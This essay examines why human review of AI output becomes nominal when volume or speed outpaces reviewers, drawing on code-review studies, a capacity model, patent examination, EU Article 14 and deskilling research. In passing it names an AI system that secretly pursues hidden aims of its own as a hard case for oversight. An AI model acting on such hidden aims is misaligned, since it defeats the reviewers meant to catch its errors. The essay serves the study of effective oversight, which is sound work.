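# Human review of AI output when reviewers cannot do the task at the system's speed or scale

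## When checking the work is beyond a reviewer's reach

Organisations that use AI systems for consequential work usually have a person check the output. A radiologist confirms a scan that software flagged, for example, or a software engineer approves a code change written overnight by an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps with little direction. Regulators rely on this arrangement. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, and the companies that sell chatbots and agents tell their users to check the results. These checks depend on reviewers having enough time, but AI systems now produce code, papers and patent applications faster than many reviewers can check them.

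In a review, a person (the reviewer) examines an AI system's output or action, before or after it takes effect, and judges whether it should stand. Human oversight is broader. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, by monitoring the system and intervening where necessary. It includes both the radiologist who corrects one patient's report and the designer who monitors results across many patients and retrains the model when they drift.

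According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, a reviewer who is to do more than sign needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome. Reviewers without enough time tend to keep approving work anyway, and they record reviews that are too quick or shallow to find an error. Review of this kind is nominal, but the reviewer is still blamed when something goes wrong. *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), a preprint by Hiroki Naito, uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this position.

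### Four shortfalls

The simplest reason review fails is that there are too many items to check, even when each is within the reviewer's competence and would take a few minutes or an hour. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's code, recorded about one billion commits (saved changes) in all of 2025 and was handling 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, by the company's own count in *When AI builds itself*. Commits and lines of code are crude measures, since many never needed a careful reader. But Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce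 anything experts could not understand. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of automating a task as falling exponentially while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time, so the gap widens between what agents can do and what people can afford to check.

A single product can also be too large for one person to review. Bodkin and colleagues point out that one piece of AI research may consist of hundreds of commits or hundreds of simultaneous agent runs, and somebody has to answer for the whole. If ten people each read a tenth, nobody has checked that the parts fit together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call a version of this "oversight illegibility": every agent's log may be readable, but no single log contains the chain of reasoning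 that led to the decision. A reviewer who wants to know why the system did something has to reconstruct the reasoning from scattered evidence. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that some of this evidence changes or disappears while the agents are still working.

Speed is a separate obstacle from volume, although the two often occur together. Suppose an agent sends a payment or deletes a file within a second of deciding to. A reviewer who needs fifteen minutes to judge the action will be too late, even if it is the only one that day. Adding reviewers can shorten a long queue, but it doesn't solve this problem. The reviewer can affect the outcome only if the system pauses before acting or the action can be undone. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray reports that Catalini's example of unverified automation is the flash crash of 2010, when complex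 automated systems in the financial markets failed in ways that people did not fully understand at the time.

Finally, the work may be too difficult for the reviewer to judge, even with unlimited time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent failures, distinguishes agents that act faster than a person can review from agents that work outside the reviewer's expertise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme form, "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is estimating from indirect tests whether a new AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. The paper's historical parallel is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light travelled through. They had decades to think about it, and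 more time to review the work would not have corrected their mistake.

Researchers study this kind of difficulty under the name "scalable oversight", a term that causes some confusion. Bodkin and colleagues quote a 2016 definition, which is about making good use of limited human oversight in training AI models, and a 2022 definition, which is about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills the task requires. Much of the research develops methods for the second problem, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges the arguments. Bodkin and colleagues knew of no literature on extending human oversight to a large volume of output, such as the code and experiments of automated research.

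When AI output is too large or arrives too fast to review in full, a competent reviewer could still judge it correctly given enough time. The practical problem is deciding what to check in the time available and what can substitute for the checks reviewers have no time to do. This problem overlaps with that of work too difficult for reviewers to judge. Bowkis and colleagues count the volume of AI-generated research among the reasons errors in it will be hard to spot, because a larger body of evidence can hide more shared mistakes. It is still useful to separate the two problems, because a remedy for lack of time won't help a reviewer who doesn't understand the work.

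### Automation complacency and automation bias

Even reviewers who have time to check a system's output may not use it. Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system because the system is usually right. Automation bias is the habit of relying on the system's output over other available evidence. It leads to what psychologists call errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the system failed to flag it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both complacency and bias from aviation and monitoring tasks, along with signs of automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. It adds that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

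In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency sets in when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, as they normally do for an overloaded reviewer. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. They also found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, so an organisation cannot count on reminding reviewers to be careful.

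### The capacity condition

How much review an organisation can really do is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the time one output takes at the depth the task requires, and C is the review capacity, the reviewer hours available in that period for reading at that depth. If a journal receives 100 papers a month and each takes six hours, it needs 600 hours. With 450, it can read three quarters of them properly. That share, C divided by V × L, is the coverage.

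L deserves as much attention as V. A patent application with three claims and a ten-page description counts as one item, and so does one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. Naito also splits the time per item into three kinds of work: identifying the type of statement (reported fact, inference or opinion), judging it by the standard that fits, and responding, for instance by writing a reasoned rejection. Better AI may shorten the judging but does little to shorten the responding, which grows with the number of outputs that people accept and then have to act on.

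When the load exceeds capacity, either some outputs go unread or all of them get a thinner reading. The number of errors that slip through in a period is

V × p × (1 − d)

where p is the share of outputs that contain an error and d is the probability that review catches a given error, counting the outputs nobody opened. This d is lower than the detection rate, the probability that a reviewer who does examine a faulty output notices the fault. If reviewers choose what to read without any hint of where the faults are, d is simply coverage times detection rate. The errors an organisation finds number V × p × d, and since these are the only ones it hears about, a falling d can pass for improving quality.

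The condition is necessary for real review but not sufficient. It covers the problem of too many items well. It only partly covers the problem of a single product that is too large, because reviewers may have enough hours between them without any one of them understanding the whole. It doesn't account for speed, since a team with hours to spare can still get to an action after it has taken effect.

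### Why extra capacity buys so little time

An overloaded organisation will naturally hire more reviewers or give them better tools. Naito's main result concerns how long that lasts. Let the load grow by a constant proportion g every year, so that after t years it is (1 + g)^t times its starting size, and let capacity start at s times the load and stay there. The load catches up after

t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

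years. At 30 percent annual growth, an organisation with twice the capacity it needs runs out in 2.6 years. Doubling capacity again buys another 2.6 years, and so does every further doubling, each of which costs twice as much as the one before. That is what it means for added capacity to delay overload only logarithmically. A permanent cut of 95 percent in the load, far more than most organisations could hope for, buys 11.4 years.

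If steady hiring also raises capacity each year by a tenth of its original size, the 2.6 years become about 3.9. Slowing the load's growth helps more. At 15 percent instead of 30, the same doubled capacity lasts five years with no further hiring, which is why Naito favours caps on the volume admitted to review. The load never overtakes capacity if capacity compounds at least as fast, but for trained human reviewers this would mean a workforce that grows as fast as the machines' output. AI tools for reviewers may improve as quickly as the agents do, but Naito argues that where a person is accountable, somebody must check the tools' verdicts too. The strength of this argument depends on how much checking the tools need.

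The model's mathematics is elementary, and Naito calls the capacity condition an "uncalibrated hypothesis", meaning that nobody has fitted it to the records of a real institution. The 30 percent is an illustration. There is evidence that volume is rising. Scientists who adopted language models increased their preprint output by between 23.7 and 89.3 percent, and applications to the Japan Patent Office reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November figure. But the first increase is a one-time jump, and the second covers a single month. Naito has no direct evidence for growth in the time per item and assumes a wide range. The conclusion that compounding load outruns steady hiring follows from the model's assumptions, but any particular date for the overload is a guess.

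### An example: 10,000 code changes a week

Suppose a company's AI agents make 10,000 changes to its software every week, about one a minute around the clock. Reading a change carefully takes 15 minutes, which is enough for about 50 lines at the often recommended pace of 200 lines an hour. The company has 20 reviewers, each with 25 hours a week for review after meetings and other duties. Reading every change would take 2,500 hours a week, but the reviewers have 500 hours in total, so they can read 20 percent of the changes.

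Suppose further that 1 percent of the changes are faulty, that a proper reading catches 60 percent of faults, and that the reviewers pick changes at random. A week then looks like this:

| | Changes | Faulty | Caught | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read properly | 2,000 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Not read | 8,000 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 12 | 88 |

In Naito's terms, d is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percent, and 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.88 gives the same 88. To read every change, the company would need 100 reviewers, and they would still miss 40 faults a week, since a careful reader misses four in ten. If the number of changes grew by 30 percent a year, the company would need 130 reviewers after one year and about 370 after five.

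More accurate agents can still let more faults through if they also produce more work. Naito describes an agency whose applications triple while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. The company fares worse because its number of reviewers does not grow with the number of changes. At 30,000 changes a week and a fault rate of 0.5 percent, there are 150 faults. The same 2,000 readings now cover less than 7 percent of the changes and find 6 of the faults, so 144 pass. The reviewers would report half as many faults as before, while the number reaching the company's software rose by more than 60 percent.

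The figures are invented, and they are round to make them easy to remember. Code is also an imperfect example, because Naito's growth argument is meant for fields such as patent examination, where no mechanical check can establish correctness and anyone may submit. Programs can test much code automatically, and a company can tell its own agents to slow down. The weekly arithmetic still holds, but the forecast of ever-growing overload applies only if the company doesn't limit the volume.

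The other important simplification is that reviewers choose changes at random. Reviewers who know which changes affect payments or passwords will read those first, and may catch more than 12 faults, or at least the more expensive ones. Management may also want a reviewer's name on every change. Reviewers would then have to spread the 500 hours over all 10,000 changes, at three minutes each, and the company would gain only if a three-minute look catches more than 12 faults in every 100.

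## What happens when people are told to review everything

Reviewing a 50-line change in three minutes means reading 1,000 lines an hour, five times the recommended pace. A manager may still see no harm in requiring a reviewer's name on all 10,000 changes, because the same 500 hours now reach every change instead of a fifth of them. Whether it does harm depends on how the chance of catching a fault rises with reading time. If the two rose in strict proportion, a fifth of the time would cut the detection rate from 60 percent to 12 percent. The reviewers would then catch 12 of the week's 100 faults, the same number as before.

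Real faults vary in how long they take to find. Anyone can spot a password in the code within seconds, so a quick look at every change catches more faults of that kind than a careful look at a fifth of the changes. Reviewers can find other faults only after working out what the change is for and which parts of the software depend on it. If that takes ten minutes, reviewers limited to three minutes per change will find none of these faults in the 10,000 changes. Under the old arrangement, they had a 12 percent chance of catching each one.

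The limit also gives reviewers a reason to approve. A reviewer who approves a change can move on at once, while one who suspects a fault has to confirm it, describe it and later read the corrected version. If that takes an extra 15 minutes, the reviewer falls five changes behind.

Coverage has dropped from 20 percent to zero and the reviews have become nominal, but the company's records show an improvement because a person has now approved every change. Whether a quick review is nominal depends on its purpose. Three minutes is enough to search a change for leaked passwords, and the review becomes nominal only when the company counts it as a check on everything else.

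### Signs of nominal review

Review software usually logs when a reviewer opened an item and when they decided, so an organisation can look for nominal review without watching anyone work. The easiest check is whether review time rises with complexity. At 200 lines an hour, a 10-line change takes three minutes and a 400-line change takes two hours. If the log shows about three minutes for both, reviewers are not reading the long ones in full. A short average time on its own is weaker evidence, because most changes may be tiny.

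Approval rates are harder to interpret. If one change in 100 is faulty and careful reviewers catch 60 percent of the faults, they would reject about 60 of 10,000 changes, so good review at this company would produce an approval rate of about 99.4 percent. A careful reviewer would have a better than even chance of approving 100 changes in a row, but only about a 5 percent chance of approving 500 in a row, so a run that long is a reasonable basis for asking questions. A rate that never changes is more suspicious. If a new version of the agent triples the number of faults, rejections should rise from 60 to about 180, and if they stay at 60, the reviewers are probably approving out of habit.

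*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build, defend and test software, proposes a similar comparison between how often reviewers override the machine and how often it is known to err. An operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing, whatever the official process is. The error rate has to come from a source other than the reviewers, since reviewers who miss faults will also undercount them. The paper also proposes that reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the machine's, so that the differences can be counted. This suits a medical scan or a loan application better than a code change, where the machine's output is the thing under review.

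The same paper compares the median review time with the time available for a decision. If a competent reviewer needs more time than is available, the paper recommends removing the action from the review queue and letting the system act within fixed limits.

All of these signs can expose nominal review, but good figures don't prove that reviewers are checking the work. A reviewer can log an hour on a change by leaving it open without reading it. Testing whether reviewers catch faults requires knowing where some of the faults are.

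### What the records of code review show

Most of the evidence comes from software companies, because their tools record each pull request (a programmer's request to add a change to the shared code) along with its comments and approvals. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Meta, the owner of Facebook, the number of significant lines per human-submitted change grew by 105.9 percent in a year and the number of changes per developer grew by 51 percent. If the two averages describe the same work, each developer now produces about three times as many lines for someone else to read. AI agents account for more than 80 percent of the growth in the number of changes. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. These figures measure volume and delay, not how well reviewers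 read the changes.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), the largest study of what reviewers do under this pressure, found that they slow down. It used data from an analytics company whose software tracks engineering teams to compare changes at firms that had just adopted AI coding agents with changes over the same months at firms that had not. In the August version, which covers 718 firms, agents raised lines written by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. The effect on finished work was too small to distinguish from zero, and the data ruled out a rise of more than 12 percent. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision before approval.

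Figures from the November version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, appear in Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*:

| After a firm adopts AI coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks (a borderline result) | +13.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time from the start of review to approval | +58.5% |
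| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

Woodruff, who writes about software design, argued that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp, then withdrew the claim a day later after reading the paper. The withdrawal was fair on these numbers, since the firms moved people from writing code to checking it and reviewers commented more on each change. But extra reading can't explain all of the added review time. If reviewers had spent 58.5 percent more time working on each pull request, with 35.7 percent more pull requests to review, review labour would have more than doubled. It rose by 43.4 percent, so much of the added time was probably waiting, unless the labour estimate leaves something out.

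The paper also comes closer than most to measuring missed errors, because it counts bug reports. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption. That is mildly reassuring, but bug reports cover only the bugs that someone noticed and filed, and Woodruff points out that the paper has no data on outages or other incidents. The firms studied also pay to analyse their engineering, so they are likely to be more disciplined than most.

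*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, over 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience with agents' code, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. The paper argues that improvements in the agents don't explain the rise, because approvals increased with each reviewer's experience and not with the calendar. The size of the typical change stayed flat, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Experienced reviewers may also have learnt which tasks to give an agent, in which case they would be right to approve more. The study measures approvals and comments, so it can't show whether reviewers had good reason to trust the code or had become complacent.

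Review time can be misleading evidence of care. The delay before a review grew to several times its earlier length, which the paper attributes to changes sitting in a queue, while reviewers' comments became sparser. A company that looked only at how long reviews took might have concluded that its reviewers were becoming more thorough.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) suggests how some reviews can become more careful while others become nominal. It examines one company that told its developers to double their output. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests received about 9 percent more human comments than others and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to acceptance. But the median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. These silent approvals are suspicious because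 the number of commented reviews didn't rise with the number of changes. A silent approval may still follow a careful reading, since most changes have nothing wrong with them.

It is less certain that AI agents are the cause. Bodkin and colleagues tracked the number of human comments per thousand changed lines from the start of 2024. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36 percent of its starting level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46 percent for those without. Some of the second group surely contained AI-written code that the detection methods missed. The rate also falls when changes get longer but receive the same number of comments. It halves if the average length doubles, as it did at Meta. Even so, each line is getting much less discussion than it did.

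*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers in 103 repositories that had adopted agents with 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. The developers who worked with agents also tested slightly more and wrote much longer descriptions of their changes, which would be surprising if they had stopped caring. Awan concludes that the decline in review reflects wider changes in software development. This conflicts with the claim in *Habituation at the Gate* that the shift is specific to agents. Neither study counted the faults that reviewers let through, which might have shown whether the decline matters.

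I would rely most on Chen and Stratton for what typical well-run firms do, and on the single-company study for differences that may not show up in an average.

### The shortcuts developers take

Interviews give a better idea of what happens during a quick review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used agents daily, in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers said that reviewing an agent's code was slow because they hadn't written it and understood it only superficially. They also had to restart the review each time they asked for a correction, because the agent might have changed something else. One correction can therefore double the reading time, for example from 15 minutes to 30.

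To cope, many developers checked something easier than the code. Some approved the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Others relied on test results. One developer argued that if people could guarantee the tests, nobody would need to look at the code, which is true, but people would then have to do all of their reviewing on the tests. Developers also skimmed function names, the agent's stated reasons or summaries for signs that something was off, though a summary written by the agent is unlikely to reveal a mistake that the agent didn't notice.

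The most worrying shortcut was to trust the agent more with unfamiliar work. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, and told the interviewers, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." The time spent and lines read would make this look like a thorough review in the log, but the developer lacked the knowledge to see what might be wrong. Another developer gave the same task to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can easily make the same mistake.

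Some developers reviewed more carefully than others. One approved every line of code that went into a large existing system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. Dhanorkar and colleagues first disagreed over whether the shortcuts were risky or a sensible way to cope, and eventually called them imperfect but necessary. Their study can't show which view is right, because it recorded what developers said they did but not what they missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the tasks the developers gave to agents were fairly small. Longer tasks would presumably make the shortcuts more tempting.

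### Patent examiners with less time

The evidence that hurried review lets more errors through comes from outside software, in patent examination. Patent examiners search earlier patents and publications for anything that shows an invention is not new. When examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. Naito cites research which found that they then search less and grant more patents, and that these patents are less likely to be valid on average.

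It makes sense that examiners who are short of time err toward approval. They need a reason to refuse an application, and that reason is often a document that takes time to find. If they run out of time before finding it, they approve the application. Code reviewers are in much the same position, since "I didn't have time to understand this" is rarely an acceptable reason to reject a colleague's work.

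An invalid patent is one that the examiner should have refused, so the validity of granted patents is some evidence of missed errors, while the counts of comments and approvals are not. However, the research is about people checking other people's work, and promotion can change more about an examiner's job than the hours. The research supports the view that less time per item means worse review, but it doesn't show what share of errors reviewers would catch in three-minute readings of AI-written code.

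### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so it probably doesn't cover the company's coding agents. Organisations sometimes say that the law, usually meaning this article, requires a person to approve everything. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act, and marks no changes to this article.

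Most of Article 14 is about how providers design a system and what they enable people to do with it. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system at all
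- stop it safely
- stay aware of automation bias.

The list doesn't require a person to read each output, and the article sets no minimum time per item, share of outputs to review or detection rate. A company that monitors a system and carefully reads a well-chosen part of its output could have a better claim to effective oversight than one whose staff sign off every output at three minutes each. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent automation bias, so making reviewers aware of it may satisfy the article's requirement without improving their judgement much.

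The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requires human review of individual outputs, but only of the matches the organisation wants to act on.

How much a second verifier helps depends on how carefully both people check. If each wrongly confirms 40 percent of false matches when working carefully, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm the same false match 16 percent of the time. If each only glances at the screen and wrongly confirms 90 percent, both will confirm it 81 percent of the time. Their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since a close lookalike may fool both. Requiring a second verifier also doubles the work. At five minutes per check, 200 matches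 a day take 33 hours to verify instead of 17. If the employer adds no staff, each match is likely to get two cursory checks instead of one careful check.

The rule also has a large gap, because it doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum when EU or national law considers double verification disproportionate. A false match in these areas can do a person serious harm.

### If the AI makes fewer mistakes than people

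People don't need to review everything an AI system produces if it is accurate enough, just as nobody demands a second reader for every calculation a spreadsheet makes. But making fewer mistakes than the people who used to do the work is not enough, because their work was reviewed too.

Suppose that, before the company used agents, its programmers wrote 2,000 changes a week and 2 percent were faulty. The 20 reviewers had just enough time to read them all. They caught 24 of the 40 faults and let 16 through, or 0.8 percent of changes. Only 1 percent of the agents' changes are faulty, but review now catches just 12 percent of those. So 0.88 percent of changes reach the company's software with a fault, slightly more than before. Because the agents write 10,000 changes a week, the weekly number has risen from 16 to 88. Without review, the agents would need a fault rate of 0.8 percent to match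 the old rate per change, or 0.16 percent to match the old weekly total.

Which comparison is fairer depends on how useful the extra changes are. If each is as useful as the old ones, a company might accept more faults in total to get more software. But Chen and Stratton found that finished work grew much less than code, which is a reason to doubt that the extra changes are usually that useful.

Meta's experience is the best evidence for the objection. Its automated system, RADAR, approves some code changes without waiting for a human reviewer. It had examined more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use when Adams and colleagues reported on it. Engineers later reversed these changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and they caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These outcomes are more informative than approval counts. But RADAR accepts only changes that it rates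 as low-risk, and it excludes sensitive areas such as code subject to financial reporting rules, so we should expect the changes it accepts to cause less trouble whoever reviewed them. The figures show that Meta can pick out changes that need little human attention, but not that its AI reviewer is better than a person or that light review would be safe for the changes RADAR excludes.

Sorting is still much better than giving every change three minutes. Adams and colleagues describe a risk score that might flag 10 percent of changes and capture 60 percent of those that cause incidents. If the example company had a score that worked as well on its faults, the 1,000 flagged changes would contain 60 of the week's 100 faults. Reviewers would need 250 hours to read those changes properly and would catch 36 of the faults. If they spent the other 250 hours on a random 1,000 of the remaining changes,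 they would catch about 3 more. They would therefore catch 39 faults instead of 12 in the same 500 hours, although the gain would shrink if the flagged changes were longer than average and took more time to read.

The company would then leave 8,000 changes a week without human review, and it should record them as unreviewed. It also needs to measure their fault rate before it can call the risk acceptable. Approvals can't provide that rate, because a reviewer who looked carefully and found nothing leaves the same approval as one who didn't look.

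## The usual remedy: having reviewers do the task by hand

A common proposal for keeping reviewers careful is manual rotation, in which they regularly do the underlying task themselves, without the AI system. For example, a programmer who normally reviews an agent's code might write some changes unaided every Friday, and a radiologist might read some scans without the software's marks.

People recommend having reviewers do the task by hand for two reasons. Reviewers who have watched a system get everything right for an hour stop looking closely, and doing the work themselves for a while may restore their attention. The practice is also meant to maintain their skill, because reviewers who haven't written code for a year may no longer recognise a mistake, however hard they look.

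A rotation schedule that keeps reviewers attentive may do little to maintain their skill, and vice versa. Ten minutes of manual work in the middle of a shift could restore a reviewer's attention without teaching them anything. A week of manual work every summer might preserve their skill, but it won't relieve boredom months later.

### From the control room to the AI agent

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) suggested giving operators of industrial plants "hands-on control for a short period in each shift". By then, operators mostly watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. She added that employers who found the suggestion laughable would have to provide simulator practice instead.

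Her main concern was skill. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly, in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Operators who have spent a long time only watching may be beginners again. Their knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also have to take over when something is already wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than usual.

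Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. Software companies may be in a similar position now, since many of their reviewers learned to program before agents could do it for them.

Operators also learn the plant's current state by controlling it by hand. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no such preparation, and a simulator can't supply this knowledge. Simulators also can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted simulator training to teach general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses to known faults.

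Mitchell and colleagues applied the idea to AI agents in August 2026. To preserve skill, they want people who oversee agents to do the underlying task regularly without AI. Otherwise an organisation may end up with nobody who understands the work well enough to oversee it. To protect attention, they recommend moving people between different tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, to prevent fatigue and the habit of deferring to the agent. They also suggest letting people choose whether and when to see the AI's answer, so that they can work unaided on any day.

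They wrote a position paper, and they don't expect any single measure to be enough. The best direct evidence that a period of manual work improves monitoring comes from a 1990s flight simulation.

### Ten minutes of manual control

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured how quickly people stop checking. They had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed.

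For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the first group was substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures. When monitoring was the only task, the difference disappeared and participants detected failures very efficiently.

Having a person do the task by hand for a while breaks the routine without making the automation any worse. An employer could also try to keep people alert by making the automation less predictable, but Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would then stop trusting it.

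Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this directly. Participants again steered and managed fuel while they monitored an automated task, this time one that tracked the state of the engines. They worked for three 30-minute sessions under one of these arrangements:

- Everyone in the "model-based" group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then handed it back to the automation.
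- In the "performance-based" group, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard took over, at the same point and for the same ten minutes.
- In the control groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

For the first 40 minutes with automation, all the groups were poor at detecting its failures. The two groups that then took manual control for ten minutes detected significantly more failures for the rest of the experiment. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the gain probably came from better attention or a fresher sense of how the engines behaved.

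The result for the performance-based group is especially useful to an employer because it suggests that the employer can assign manual work only to the reviewers who need it. To do this, the employer must identify those reviewers, for example by placing known errors in reviewers' queues.

The experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts, because it ended about 40 minutes after the automation resumed. The control groups also had no comparable break in their routine, so some other interruption might have worked just as well.

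Another way to keep people engaged is to have them always do part of the task. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tried this with 204 students in an air traffic control simulation. For half of the students, the software found aircraft on course to pass too close to each other and moved one out of the way. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs that might conflict, and the students decided which ones would and moved the aircraft themselves. In both versions, the software handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six.

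The students who made the decisions themselves were faster to resolve the conflicts that the software missed. All of the students had trained on the manual task that same day, so the others were probably not slower because they had lost skill. But students in both groups resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was higher than usual for them. Giving extra manual work to an already overloaded reviewer could therefore make their monitoring worse.

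Rotation also uses up review time. Suppose the software company with 10,000 changes a week copied the 1996 schedule and had its reviewers do ten minutes of manual work after every 40 minutes of review. This would take 100 of their 500 hours. They would read 1,600 changes instead of 2,000, and those changes would contain 16 faults instead of 20. To catch the same 12 faults as before, the reviewers would have to raise their detection rate from 60 to 75 percent. The manual work may still be useful in itself, even if it doesn't help them find more faults.

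### What pilots forget

Airlines have worried about skill loss for longer than most employers, because the autopilot does much of the flying but pilots must be able to take over. Gan and Gan (2026) collect the main findings in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

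Gan and Gan cite a 2014 simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots who relied on automation kept their ability to handle the controls better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and working out what to do next. A broader 1998 review, which they also cite, similarly found that unused cognitive skills and skills that depend on accuracy fade faster than physical ones. This is a problem for reviewers of AI output, because their work is almost entirely cognitive.

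Recent practice seems to matter. In a test of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that recent flying predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better than total flight experience or time since flight school did. Long experience may therefore be a poor guarantee that a reviewer can still do the task. However, the researchers didn't assign pilots to different amounts of practice, so pilots who flew by hand more often may have differed in other ways.

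### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The closest evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can point out suspicious areas during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether doctors who had become used to such software performed differently without it.

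Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. After it arrived, the rate in colonoscopies they did without it was 22.4 percent. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but its size is very uncertain.

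It is harder to say that the software caused the drop. The figure, which doctors call the adenoma detection rate, depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on how well doctors spot them. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a finding that younger patients did, so a younger group would lower the figure even if the doctors were as good as ever. When the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after exposure to AI.

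That adjustment can't remove every difference between the two periods. The study was observational, so the researchers compared results before and after without randomly assigning doctors to use AI. Gan and Gan point out that such a study can't separate lost skill from changes in effort, patient mix or other conditions. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Other researchers who followed the use of AI in colonoscopy reported that detection had not declined and that they found no evidence of deskilling, though they too wanted larger and longer studies.

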